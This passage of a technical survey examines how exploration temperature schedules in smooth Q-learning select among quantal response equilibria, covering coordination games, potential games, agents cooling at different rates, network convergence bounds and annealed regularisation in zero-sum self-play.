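whereas A is risk-dominant if $\ell_1\ell_2 > m_1m_2$. In the example, the sums of square roots are 4.58 and 4.47, so the rule correctly picks A. The rule is exact for one special kind of noise and approximate for softmax. Zhang compares six kinds of noise, including softmax and the normal distribution, and finds that the boundary between the two outcomes hardly moves.

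The two criteria agree when the agents have equal stakes, meaning that each agent's two losses add up to the same total. Every symmetric two-by-two coordination game meets this condition. The criteria also agree when both agents lose more by deviating from the same equilibrium, whatever the stakes.

Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, reach the same conditions as Zhang and Hofbauer by a different method. They consider any noise that affects both agents in the same way, depends only on payoff differences, and does not favour an action because of its label. They map every state that could be a QRE under some such noise. In many games, the map connects uniform play to only one Nash equilibrium, which is always the risk-dominant one. In the rest, including the game above, it connects uniform play to more than one.

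The result also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying agent 2's payoffs by ten changes neither the Nash equilibria nor which of them is risk-dominant, because both products grow by the same factor. But it gives agent 2 more at stake than agent 1, and Zhang's conditions then select B. Because temperature is in units of payoff, when agents with rewards on different scales have equal temperatures, the one with the larger rewards in effect explores less throughout.

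### Potential games

The results so far concern two agents with two actions each. In potential games of any size, the learners climb the landscape that Leonardos and Piliouras call the modified potential,

$$\Phi_T(x) = \Phi(x) + \sum_k T_k H(x_k)$$

where $\Phi$ is the expected value of the game's potential and $H(x_k) = -\sum_i x_{ki}\ln x_{ki}$ is the entropy of agent $k$'s strategy. To see why learning only moves uphill at constant temperatures, write $\tilde r_{ki} = r_{ki} - T_k\ln x_{ki}$ for the payoff of an action plus a bonus for being rare. Under smooth Q-learning, the probability of an action grows at a rate equal to the difference between its $\tilde r_{ki}$ and the agent's average, $\bar r_k$. In an exact potential game, this gives

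$$\frac{d\Phi_T}{dt} = \sum_k\sum_i x_{ki}\,(\tilde r_{ki}-\bar r_k)^2$$

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it is positive unless each agent's actions all have the same payoff including the bonus, which is the condition for a QRE. Play therefore cannot cycle, so it converges to QRE in these games. The same argument works for weighted potential games after rescaling each agent's payoffs and temperature.

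Agents who cool slowly start on the single peak near uniform play and stay on it as it moves, while other peaks appear elsewhere. This resembles a common optimisation method that solves a smoothed version of a problem and then gradually removes the smoothing. One might hope that the agents end at the global maximum of the potential.

Leonardos and Piliouras simulated two agents with ten actions each in a potential game with random potential values between 0 and 10. They ran the simulation 100 times, starting once near each pair of pure actions, and both agents used the one-cycle schedule. Before exploration rose, the runs had settled at various local maxima. At peak exploration they all reached uniform play, and as exploration fell they all moved to the global maximum.

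All 100 runs ended at the same place, as the theory predicts once exploration is high enough to leave a single QRE. That prediction does not imply that they would end at the best place, as they did. Because the runs all follow the same path after exploration peaks, they amount to only one success at reaching the best place, in one randomly generated game.

Zhang's thesis contains a counterexample. Two agents choose among three actions, and both receive the payoff in the following table.

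| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The agents always receive the same payoff, so that payoff is a potential function for the game. It reaches its global maximum of 6 when both agents choose action 1. Yet Zhang finds, using the game-theory software Gambit, that in the limiting logit equilibrium both choose action 2, with a payoff of 5.

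Action 3 has an average payoff of 3 against an opponent who chooses uniformly, compared with 2.67 for the other two, so both agents first favour action 3. Action 2 then does better than action 1, because its payoff against action 3 is 3 instead of 2. Action 1 therefore becomes rarer, which makes it even less attractive. In the QRE, the probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 go from 0.27, 0.35 and 0.39 at a temperature of 2 to 0.12, 0.50 and 0.39 at 1.5, and to 0.04, 0.66 and 0.30 at 1.2. The branch has no turning point along the way, so slow cooling leads the agents to action 2.

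The QRE near action 1 appear only when the temperature falls below about 1.79. By then, both agents choose action 1 only about 22% of the time, and learning does not take them across the valley to the new peak. Cooling more slowly would not help, since the agents already follow their own peak perfectly. Action 1 is the best reply whenever the other agent chooses it at least half the time. Zhang notes that this property is enough for an equilibrium to be selected under many other theories, including some in which agents never stop making rare random mistakes.

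Zhang also gives a condition that does guarantee the outcome in a symmetric game between two agents. If both agents choosing action A is an equilibrium, the principal branch leads to it when A has a higher total payoff than every other action B against every set of opposing actions that includes both A and B. With two actions, this condition is the same as risk dominance. In the three-action game, action 1 fails the condition because its total payoff against all three actions is 8, while action 3's is 9.

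Actions that no sensible agent would use can also change the result. In one of Zhang's examples, two agents each get 5 if both choose the first action and 4 if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the agent who chose the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. The equilibrium where both choose the first action is risk-dominant, and the principal branch leads to it. Zhang then adds a third action that does worse than the second whatever the opponent does.

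| Own action | Opponent chooses 1 | Opponent chooses 2 | Opponent chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The principal branch now leads to the second equilibrium. Neither agent chooses the third action once exploration ends, but at high temperature each chooses it about a third of the time, and the second action earns 7 against it. Zhang proves that in any symmetric two-agent game, adding one suitable action of this kind can make the branch lead to any chosen strict symmetric equilibrium, where both agents choose the same action and would lose by deviating. The actions a designer gives the agents can therefore matter as much as the payoffs at the equilibria.

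### Annealing as a way to compute equilibria

Because the principal branch starts at a known point and usually ends at a Nash equilibrium, tracing it is also a way to compute one. Gambit does this with Turocy's method. At each step, the program calculates the direction of the curve, moves a short distance along it and corrects the error. Bland and Turocy report that most of the computing time goes into calculating expected payoffs, because finding the direction requires knowing how each action's payoff depends on the probabilities of every other agent's actions. The number of combinations of actions grows quickly with the number of agents.

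*Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp et al., 2021) adapts the idea to games too large for exact tracing. Its algorithm starts at infinite temperature and alternates between lowering the temperature slightly and re-solving for the equilibrium by gradient descent. The paper proves that a basic version reaches the limiting logit equilibrium if it has exact gradients and if the temperature never has to rise along the branch. The practical versions estimate the gradients from sampled play. Agents on a fixed cooling schedule also rely on the temperature never having to rise, and this assumption can fail even in typical games.

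An algorithm can also stop at a low positive temperature. With $n$ actions, the entropy bonus in a QRE is at most $T\ln n$, so no agent can gain more than that by deviating. With ten actions and a temperature of 0.01, this bound is 0.023 in units of payoff. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses low-temperature QRE as approximate Nash equilibria and searches for them with optimisation methods common in machine learning.

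That paper also calculates how rare an action can become. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each agent has $m$ actions, every action in a QRE has a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(m-1)\,e^{1/T}}$$

With ten actions and a temperature of 0.1, the minimum probability of choosing an action is about five in a million. An optimiser that knows the payoffs can work with probabilities this small, but a learner that must try an action to find out its value would almost never try one this unlikely.

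Cooling may also make learning less stable. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) studies more elaborate learning rules based on the replicator equation. A lower temperature brings their rest points closer to Nash equilibrium, but the paper's guarantee that play returns to the rest point after a small disturbance fails below a certain temperature. The temperature condition is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so play may remain stable below it. Smooth Q-learning in a potential game avoids this problem at any fixed positive temperature, because play that starts close to an isolated peak of the modified potential can only climb back towards it.

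## What if agents cool at different rates or in a different order?

A schedule can only move up and down a line when both agents share one temperature, but if each has its own, the schedule is a path through a plane, with agent 1's temperature $T_1$ on one axis and agent 2's temperature $T_2$ on the other. Two paths with the same start and end points can cross different parts of the plane and lead to different equilibria.

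Yang and colleagues' first example is the following game. It is close to the game in which cooling at equal temperatures missed the risk-dominant equilibrium, except that agent 2 earns 4 instead of 5 when both agents choose action 2.

| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes action 1 | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 takes action 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 4 |

Agent 1 earns more at the action 1 equilibrium and agent 2 earns more at the action 2 equilibrium. The products of their losses from deviating are $10 \times 2$ and $5 \times 4$, so the two equilibria tie on risk dominance. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 take action 1. The QRE satisfy

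$$T_1\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = 15y-5, \qquad T_2\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = 6x-4$$

Action 1 is therefore the better choice for agent 1 when $y$ is above 1/3, and for agent 2 when $x$ is above 2/3.

### The first agent to cool

Suppose both agents start at a temperature of 5, where there is only one QRE, and slowly cool to 0.5. The two schedules below differ only in which agent cools first. The entries are $x$ and $y$ at the QRE that play follows.

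| Stage | Agent 1 cools first | Agent 2 cools first |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 5 | 0.61, 0.48 | 0.61, 0.48 |
| One at 0.5, the other still at 5 | 0.9997, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.009 |
| Both at 0.5 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.00005, 0.0003 |

If one agent cools while its partner is still exploring heavily, it commits to whichever action does better against a nearly random partner. This is action 1 for agent 1 and action 2 for agent 2. By the time the partner cools, the agent that cooled first has become predictable, and the partner does best by matching it. In this game, whichever agent cools first gets its preferred equilibrium.

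The order makes no such difference in the Stag Hunt, where hare is each hunter's better choice against a partner who acts at random. The hunter who cools first commits to hare, and the other follows.

### The inverting temperature

Agent 2 does not have to be as hot as 5 for agent 1 to get its way. To find the threshold, suppose agent 1 explores so heavily that $x$ is close to one half. Agent 2's log-odds of taking action 1 are then $(6 \times 0.5 - 4)/T_2 = -1/T_2$. As agent 1 begins to cool, it favours action 1 if $y$ is above 1/3, which corresponds to log-odds of $-\ln 2$. The two are equal when

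$$T_2 = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44$$

Yang and colleagues call this the inverting temperature. Above it, agent 2 is random enough that agent 1 follows its own preference. Below it, agent 2 leans towards action 2 strongly enough to bring agent 1 along. In general, if $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the agents' losses from deviating at the first equilibrium, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ their losses at the second, the inverting temperature is

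$$T_{inv} = \frac{m_2-\ell_2}{2\ln(\ell_1/m_1)}$$

where the actions are numbered so that $\ell_1$ is larger than $m_1$. If $m_2$ is no larger than $\ell_2$, both agents lean the same way and no positive temperature of agent 2 changes the direction.

The inverting temperature can be used to choose the equilibrium. The procedure holds agent 2's temperature on one side of it, heats agent 1 until only one QRE remains, cools agent 1, and then cools agent 2. The agents end at action 1 if agent 2 is held above the inverting temperature and at action 2 if it is held below. The next table shows both versions, each starting near the equilibrium that the procedure is meant to leave.

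| Temperature of agent 1 | $x$, $y$ with agent 2 held at 2 | $x$, $y$ with agent 2 held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at the start | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.9997, 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.35, 0.13 |
| 1, after cooling | 0.997, 0.73 | 0.009, 0.02 |

The column with agent 2 at temperature 2 is the example from Yang and colleagues described earlier, in which heating and cooling agent 1 alone moves the pair to the better equilibrium. Agent 2 then takes action 1 only 73% of the time because it is still exploring, and cooling it raises that to nearly 100%.

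The procedure doesn't need to heat agent 1 all the way to 5. With agent 2's temperature at 2, the QRE near action 2 disappears when agent 1's temperature passes 1.51. Play then moves to a QRE where agent 1 takes action 1 about 98% of the time, up from about 26% just before. Heating agent 1 further only makes it more random again.

Agent 2 has to cool last because at the peak temperatures of 5 and 2, $x$ is 0.57, and action 1 is better for agent 2 only when $x$ is above 2/3. If agent 2 cools first, it moves towards action 2. Once $y$ falls below 1/3, action 2 is better for agent 1 too, and cooling agent 1 then completes the move to the wrong equilibrium.

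If agent 1 cools first, $x$ rises, because action 1 is already the better choice for agent 1 when $y$ is 0.43. When agent 1's temperature falls to about 3.61, $x$ passes 2/3 and action 1 becomes better for agent 2 too. Cooling agent 2 then strengthens the move toward action 1 instead of reversing it. Yang and colleagues' procedure cools agent 1 to zero before agent 2 starts to cool. In this game agent 2 could safely start earlier, but not before agent 1's play has responded. If learning is slow, a short lead in the schedule may have no effect.

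Yang and colleagues prove that this control over the outcome exists in every two-by-two coordination game where one agent loses more by deviating from one equilibrium and the other agent loses more by deviating from the other. If both agents lose more by deviating from the same equilibrium, exploration can move them only to that one.

### A map of the temperature plane

The critical temperature is now a curve, because how much agent 1 must explore depends on how much agent 2 explores. Solving the QRE equations for this game gives the following points on that curve.

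| Temperature of agent 2 | Critical temperature of agent 1 | QRE that disappears above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.49 | near action 1 |
| 1 | 3.95 | near action 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.87 | near action 2 |
| 2 | 1.51 | near action 2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | near action 2 |

The amounts of exploration partly substitute for each other. In the Stag Hunt at equal temperatures, a fold occurs when the feedback between the hunters is as strong as the damping from exploration. With separate temperatures, the corresponding condition, which follows from Kianercy and Galstyan's stability analysis, involves a product:

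$$15\,x(1-x)\times 6\,y(1-y) = T_1T_2$$

The feedback passes through both agents, so it can persist even when one is fairly random, if the other is very predictable. Because $x(1-x)$ and $y(1-y)$ are at most 1/4, three QRE are possible only if $T_1T_2$ is at most $90/16$, or about 5.6. This condition is not sufficient. When both temperatures are 2, the product is 4, but there is only one QRE.

A single agent can also eliminate an equilibrium if its temperature is high enough. If agent 2's temperature is above $4/\ln 2$, or about 5.77, then $y$ stays above 1/3 even when agent 1 never takes action 1. Agent 1 then always has a reason to switch to action 1, so no QRE exists near action 2, whatever agent 1's temperature. Likewise, if agent 1's temperature is above about 14.4, no QRE exists near action 1. In both cases, the agent that explores too much eliminates the equilibrium it prefers.

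The region with three QRE lies next to the corner where both temperatures are zero and is bounded by two fold curves. The QRE near action 1 disappears at one curve, and the QRE near action 2 disappears at the other. The curves meet at a sharp point, called a cusp, where $T_1 \approx 3.64$ and $T_2 \approx 1.46$.

The QRE form a surface over the temperature plane, with its height showing how often agent 1 takes action 1. Where temperatures are high, the surface has a single layer. Closer to the low-temperature corner it has a pleat, where three layers lie above the same point. The top and bottom layers are the stable QRE, and the middle layer is the unstable one. The edges of the pleat are the folds, and the cusp is the point where the pleat begins. A path that runs off an edge jumps to another layer, but a path that goes around the cusp can move from the top layer to the bottom one without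 jumping.

This happens when agent 2 cools first from a temperature of 5. Both agents' probabilities change gradually throughout, and play is already on the bottom layer when it reaches the region where the layers separate.

The place where the agents change sides is easy to calculate in this game because of the tie. The mixed equilibrium, at $x = 2/3$ and $y = 1/3$, lies on the line $x+y=1$, halfway between the two pure equilibria. Putting $y = 1-x$ into the QRE equations gives

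$$T_1\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = 15\left(\tfrac{2}{3}-x\right), \qquad T_2\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = 6\left(\tfrac{2}{3}-x\right)$$

Both can hold only if $T_1 = 2.5\,T_2$. At any other ratio, no QRE lies on the line, so slow cooling at a fixed ratio cannot take play across it. The agents end at action 1 if agent 1's temperature stays below 2.5 times agent 2's, and at action 2 if it stays above. The agents' stakes, 15 and 6, are in the same ratio, so when $T_1 = 2.5\,T_2$ they explore equally relative to what they have to gain. Cooling at equal temperatures therefore favours agent 1 in this game.

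If the temperature ratio changes during cooling, the outcome depends on which side of 2.5 it is on just before three QRE appear. Once play is on the top or bottom layer of the pleat, the ratio can cross 2.5 without changing the outcome, as long as the path does not reach the edge of that layer. Yang and colleagues' heated point, with temperatures of 5 and 2, is exactly on this dividing line, so the next step, cooling agent 1 or agent 2, can lead to either equilibrium.

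At a ratio of exactly 2.5, the single QRE splits smoothly in two as the temperatures pass the cusp, and neither equilibrium has an advantage. Kianercy and Galstyan derive the general conditions for such a split in a coordination game: neither pure equilibrium can risk-dominate the other, and stakes divided by temperature must be the same for both agents.

### Battle of the Sexes

Leonardos and Piliouras simulated a game of the same type, a Battle of the Sexes, without a tie. The agents earn 1.5 and 1 if both take action 1, 1 and 2 if both take action 2, and nothing if they differ. The product of the agents' losses from deviating is 1.5 at the action 1 equilibrium and 2 at the action 2 equilibrium, so the action 2 equilibrium is risk-dominant.

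In two of the runs, agent 1 followed the one-cycle schedule. Agent 2 followed the same schedule in one of these runs and the steadily falling schedule in the other. The two runs ended at different equilibria. In both, play dropped to the lower part of the QRE surface as exploration increased, but the drop was permanent in only one.

Across all combinations of the two schedules, some runs ended at one equilibrium and some at the other, but in the Stag Hunt and Pareto Coordination every run ended at the risk-dominant one. Sampling noise cannot explain the difference because the learners again received average updates.

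Leonardos and Piliouras attribute the contrast to whether the QRE surface is connected. In the Stag Hunt, a gap makes the top and middle layers of the surface a separate piece, so play can fall off its edge but not return.

In the Battle of the Sexes, the surface is connected by a middle region of QRE, where $x$ is between 1/2 and 2/3 and $y$ is between 0.4 and 1/2. Each agent there slightly favours the action of its preferred equilibrium, which is also its better response to the other's play. Moderate exploration can keep both agents in this region. When exploration falls, one of them has to switch to the other's preferred action, and the relative timing and intensity of their exploration determine which one switches.

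The same formula for the inverting temperature gives a threshold of about 1.23 for agent 2 in this game. In the QRE solutions for slow cooling from a temperature of 3, the agents end at action 1 if agent 1 cools first and at action 2 if agent 2 cools first. Action 2 is risk-dominant, so the order of cooling can override risk dominance when the agents prefer different equilibria.

Unequal exploration can matter even when both agents rank all outcomes the same way. In the ten-action potential game described earlier, all 100 of Leonardos and Piliouras's runs reached the global maximum of 10. They then repeated the simulation with agent 2's exploration reduced, so that it rose and fell along a quadratic curve instead of a straight line. All the runs, including those that started close to the global maximum, again ended at a single point, but its potential was 9.561.

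The comparison changed both the amount and the shape of agent 2's exploration, so it does not separate their effects. Differences between the agents are not always harmful. In another ten-action game, where agents receive a payoff only when their actions match, both used the rising and falling schedule with different intensities, and every run reached the best equilibrium.

### Extra rest points in games with one equilibrium

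Giving agents different temperatures can also create path dependence in a game with a single Nash equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan show that this never happens in two-by-two games when the temperatures are equal, but that some of these games have three rest points when the temperatures differ.

These payoffs match one of their examples. Agent 1 earns nothing from action 2. From action 1 it earns 1.1 if agent 2 also takes action 1 and 0.1 otherwise, so action 1 is always better for it. Agent 2 earns 0.2 if both take action 1, 0.8 if both take action 2, and nothing if they differ, so it prefers action 1 only if agent 1 takes action 1 more than 80% of the time. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to take action 1.

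Suppose agent 2 hardly explores. If agent 2 takes action 2, agent 1 gains only 0.1 from choosing action 1, and even modest exploration keeps the probability that it does so below 80%, so action 2 is the right choice for agent 2. If agent 2 takes action 1, agent 1 gains 1.1 from choosing action 1 and does so more than 80% of the time unless it explores heavily, so action 1 is the right choice for agent 2.

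Both patterns sustain themselves when agent 1's temperature is between $0.1/\ln 4$ and $1.1/\ln 4$, or about 0.07 and 0.79. At a temperature of 0.3, for example, agent 1 takes action 1 about 58% of the time in one pattern and 98% in the other. The agents are in the first pattern if agent 1 has cooled slowly from a high temperature, and in the second if it has warmed up from near zero.

Unlike the Stag Hunt, this game has a complete hysteresis loop. Cooling agent 1 below a temperature of 0.07 moves the agents from the first pattern to the second, and heating it above 0.79 moves them back. The loop disappears if agent 2 explores too much. It also disappears as both temperatures approach zero, where only the rest point near the Nash equilibrium remains. The schedule affects the outcome in this game only if agent 1 keeps exploring.

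## When does the schedule make no difference?

A schedule can affect the outcome only if more than one outcome is possible. If a game has a single QRE at the final temperatures and learning converges to it from every starting point, earlier exploration affects how long the agents take to get there but not where they settle. When the temperatures fall to zero, this also requires them to fall slowly enough for the agents to follow the QRE to its limit.

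The simplest case is a two-by-two game in which agent 1 wants to match agent 2 and agent 2 wants to mismatch agent 1. Under softmax responses, agent 1 takes action 1 more often as agent 2's probability of taking it rises, while agent 2 takes action 1 less often as agent 1's probability rises. If there were two QRE, the one where agent 1 takes action 1 more often would require agent 2 to take action 1 both more often and less often, which is impossible. Such a game therefore has one QRE at any pair of positive temperatures, and play in two-by-two games always converges. Leonardos and colleagues simulated one such game, Asymmetric Matching Pennies, with the steadily falling and one-cycle schedules. Every combination of the two schedules led to the same Nash equilibrium.

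### Competition on a network

Leonardos and colleagues prove a more general result for zero-sum network games. In these games, each agent plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbours, uses the same strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The agents' payoffs, each multiplied by a fixed positive weight $w_k$, always sum to zero. If every agent has a positive temperature, there is exactly one QRE, and smooth Q-learning converges to it exponentially fast. This holds for any number of agents, even if their temperatures differ.

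The proof measures how far play $x$ is from a QRE $p$ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero only when two probability distributions are the same. Along any path of learning,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_k w_k D(p_k\|x_k) = -\sum_k w_kT_k\big[D(p_k\|x_k)+D(x_k\|p_k)\big]$$

The payoffs don't appear on the right-hand side because their effects cancel. When they move one agent towards the QRE, they move others away by the same weighted amount. That leaves only exploration, which always reduces the distance to the QRE. A second QRE cannot exist, because agents there would stay still, yet they would also have to move towards the first.

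The formula also shows how slowly the temperature must fall. The distance shrinks at a rate of at least the lowest temperature, so agents take longer to catch up as the temperature falls. In ordinary Matching Pennies, where the QRE is a coin flip at every temperature, whether agents reach the equilibrium depends on their total exploration over time. If the temperature falls as $1/\sqrt t$, this total grows without limit and play reaches the equilibrium. If it falls as $1/t^2$, the total is finite, and the agents keep circling at a distance that depends on where they started.

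All the agents may need to explore for every run to reach the same outcome. Leonardos and colleagues simulated a line of seven agents, each rewarded for matching the next agent and mismatching the previous one. This game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. Without exploration, the even-numbered agents ended with different strategies in each of 100 runs. When only the first three agents explored, the outcomes for agents 4 and 6 still varied between runs. When all seven explored, every run reached the same quantal response equilibrium.

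### How much exploration guarantees a single QRE?

Games that are not zero-sum may need more than a little exploration. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter's softmax response to a partner who hunts stag with probability $y$ has slope

$$\frac{k\,x(1-x)}{T} \le \frac{k}{4T}, \qquad k = 2.5$$

where $x$ is the response. As in the earlier argument about high temperatures, there can be only one QRE if this slope is always below 1, which holds at any temperature above $k/4 = 0.625$. The true critical temperature is lower, at 0.363, because the slope reaches its maximum only when a hunter flips a coin. At the fold, $x$ is 0.824, and $x(1-x)$ is 0.145 instead of 0.25.

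Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, give a condition that works in any game with $N$ agents. Smooth Q-learning converges to a unique QRE if every agent's temperature satisfies

$$T_k > \delta\,(N-1)$$

The influence bound $\delta$ is the most that one other agent can change the payoff of any action by switching its own action. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag pays 3 or 0 depending on the partner, so $\delta$ is 3 and the guarantee starts at a temperature of 3. At that temperature, each hunter chooses stag 47% of the time, which is almost random play.

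Part of this gap comes from payoffs that don't affect any decision. Subtracting 1.75 from both of a hunter's payoffs whenever the partner hunts stag doesn't change the choice between stag and hare, so it doesn't change learning. But it reduces $\delta$ to 1.25, and the guarantee then starts there.

The factor $N-1$ assumes that every agent can affect every other. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, replace it with the agent's number of neighbours. They also derive a bound from how far the payoffs of linked agents are from cancelling out:

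$$T_k > \tfrac12\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

Here $\sigma$ is the norm of the sum of one linked agent's payoff matrix and the transpose of the other's, so it is zero when each link is a zero-sum game. If all links carry the same game, $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. Otherwise it is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. These two values of $\lambda$ can differ greatly, as they do in one network of 101 agents.

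| Network | Most neighbours | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 100 | 100 |
| Star, with one agent linked to all others | 100 | 10 |
| Ring | 2 | 2 |

In simulations, the lowest temperature at which Q-learning converged grew linearly with the number of agents in fully connected networks but stayed flat in ring networks.

*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to random networks, in which each pair of agents is linked with probability $p$. The largest eigenvalue is very likely to be at most the expected number of neighbours, $p(N-1)$, plus a correction that grows more slowly. In one of the paper's games, a temperature below 2 was enough for convergence even with more than 150 agents when $p$ was 0.05, but learning could fail to converge with as few as 25 agents when $p$ was 0.75.

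All these bounds are sufficient conditions. Above them the schedule can't affect where the agents settle, but below them it may still make no difference, as in the Stag Hunt between 0.363 and 0.625.

### Cooling into a cycle

A single QRE is not enough if learning doesn't converge to it. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras simulate Mismatching Pennies, in which three agents form a ring and each wants to choose differently from the previous one. With payoffs of 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, the log-odds of agent $k$'s first action follow

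$$\dot z_k = (1-2x_{k-1}) - T z_k$$

The only QRE, at every temperature, is for all three agents to flip a coin. Near this point, $x_{k-1}$ changes by a quarter of the change in $z_{k-1}$, so the equation becomes $\dot z_k = -\tfrac12 z_{k-1} - Tz_k$. Its eigenvalues are

$$-\tfrac12 - T \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac14 - T \pm \tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\,i$$

Above a temperature of 0.25, small deviations die out. Below it, they spiral outwards, and the agents go round in a cycle in which each keeps switching to escape the agent before it. (The general bound guarantees convergence only above 2, so it is again very cautious.)

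Slow cooling therefore brings the agents to the QRE and keeps them there until the temperature reaches 0.25, when the QRE loses stability. This happens without a fold, and no other equilibrium replaces the QRE. The agents cycle instead, so if training stops when the schedule ends, their final strategies depend on where in the cycle they are.

Geng and colleagues explain why exploration is essential for such equilibria. They prove that without it, learning can stretch a set of starting strategies but never shrink its suitably weighted volume, so no equilibrium in which every agent randomises over all its actions can attract all nearby play. In Mismatching Pennies at zero temperature, the set shrinks in one direction at rate $1/2$ and expands in two others at rate $1/4$ each, so the rates cancel. Exploration at temperature $T$ adds shrinkage at rate $T$ in every direction.

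Cycling can leave the agents better off than choosing by coin flip. When all three flip coins, their total payoff averages 1.5, while the cycle at low temperature mostly visits combinations with a total payoff of 2. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras found that the average collective payoff in this game fell as exploration rose.

For designers who want a stable outcome, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues propose a schedule that stops before the cycle begins. It starts above the bound and lowers the temperature of only the agent who could currently gain most by deviating. When the strategies no longer settle, it returns the last QRE the agents reached. In 500 random games on a ring of 15 agents, the schedule generally brought play closer to Nash equilibrium. However, it needs a central controller to compare the agents' potential gains and detect when convergence fails.

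### Annealing in zero-sum self-play

Programs for games such as poker often learn by playing against themselves, which is called self-play. In two-player zero-sum games, the aim is usually a strategy with low exploitability, meaning that even an opponent who knows the strategy can gain little against it. Designers add a penalty, called regularisation, for moving away from a reference strategy. If the reference is uniform play, the penalty amounts to the entropy bonus in a QRE, and the strength of the penalty is the temperature.

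Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, study a method of this kind called magnetic mirror descent. With a uniform reference, step size $\eta$ and action values $q$, each update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \big(\pi_{\text{old}}\,e^{\eta q}\big)^{1/(1+T\eta)}$$

As the steps become very small, this turns into the smooth Q-learning equation. At a fixed temperature, the method converges to a QRE, which an opponent can still exploit. *The Harder Path* (2026) reports that in regularised learning generally, a higher temperature speeds up convergence but raises the limit on how exploitable the result can be. Annealing is meant to get both speed and accuracy. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, magnetic mirror descent with entropy annealed to zero can match counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for solving poker, in games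 small enough to store in a table.

Finite steps make this harder than the smooth equation suggests. In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, each update turns small deviations by an amount proportional to $\eta$, and also pushes them slightly outwards. They shrink only if

$$2T + \eta T^2 > \eta$$

With a step size of 0.1, the temperature has to stay above about 0.05. The convergence conditions in *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also require the regularisation to exceed a multiple of the step size, so an annealed program has to shrink its steps as it lowers the regularisation. Without regularisation, the related method of mirror descent can be chaotic even in rock-paper-scissors, as *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) notes.

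The theory of annealing is incomplete. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent with annealed regularisation. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics for Continuous Multi-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that a different method, for games with continuous actions, converges to a Nash equilibrium under a suitable cooling schedule. However, the error bound falls only as $\log\log t/\log t$, so squaring the training time doesn't quite halve it. According to *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026), regularisation in games with changing states must also fall slowly enough for value estimates to keep up.

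Some methods avoid annealing. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) sets a fixed low temperature according to the accuracy required. Yu and colleagues keep the regularisation strong but replace the reference strategy with the newly learned one after each round. They prove that an idealised version moves closer to equilibrium each round and converges to a Nash equilibrium. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (Zhang and Stella, 2026) uses a learning rule that converges in zero-sum games without regularisation.

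### Several equilibria with the same value

In a two-player zero-sum game, all Nash equilibria give each agent the same payoff, but they may prescribe different behaviour. Slow cooling still selects one of them. At a QRE, neither agent gains by switching to a Nash strategy once the entropy bonus is included. A Nash strategy guarantees an agent at least the value of the game, and the two agents' values sum to zero, so the two switches considered together can't lower total payoff. They must therefore not raise total entropy, weighted by temperature:

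$$T_1H(x_1)+T_2H(x_2) \;\ge\; T_1H(x_1^*)+T_2H(x_2^*)$$

for every Nash equilibrium $x^*$. As the temperatures fall to zero in a fixed ratio, play approaches the Nash equilibrium with the most entropy. The ratio doesn't matter, because any Nash strategy of one agent can be combined with any Nash strategy of the other, so each agent ends at its own most random one.

Other algorithms may reach different equilibria. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compares solvers on 180 random games with known sets of equilibria. One of them, R-NaD, repeatedly resets its reference, as Yu and colleagues' method does. In the games where R-NaD and a version of CFR both converged, R-NaD always reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium, while the CFR version reached a less random one in 94% of them. Changing R-NaD's initial reference also changed which equilibrium it reached, so resetting the reference brings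 back a dependence on the starting point. The choice of equilibrium had little practical effect, changing payoffs against flawed opponents by less than 0.02 in Leal's test games.

But in zero-sum networks with three or more agents, the temperature ratio can matter. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each decide whether to cheat, and agent 3 decides whether to inspect. If agent 3 inspects, it pays 0.25 to each of the others and collects 1 from each cheater. If it doesn't inspect, nobody pays anything. In every Nash equilibrium, agent 3 never inspects, and the other two cheat with probabilities that add up to at most 0.5.

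If $q$ is the probability of inspection, the QRE satisfies

$$T_1\ln\frac{x_1}{1-x_1} = T_2\ln\frac{x_2}{1-x_2} = -q$$

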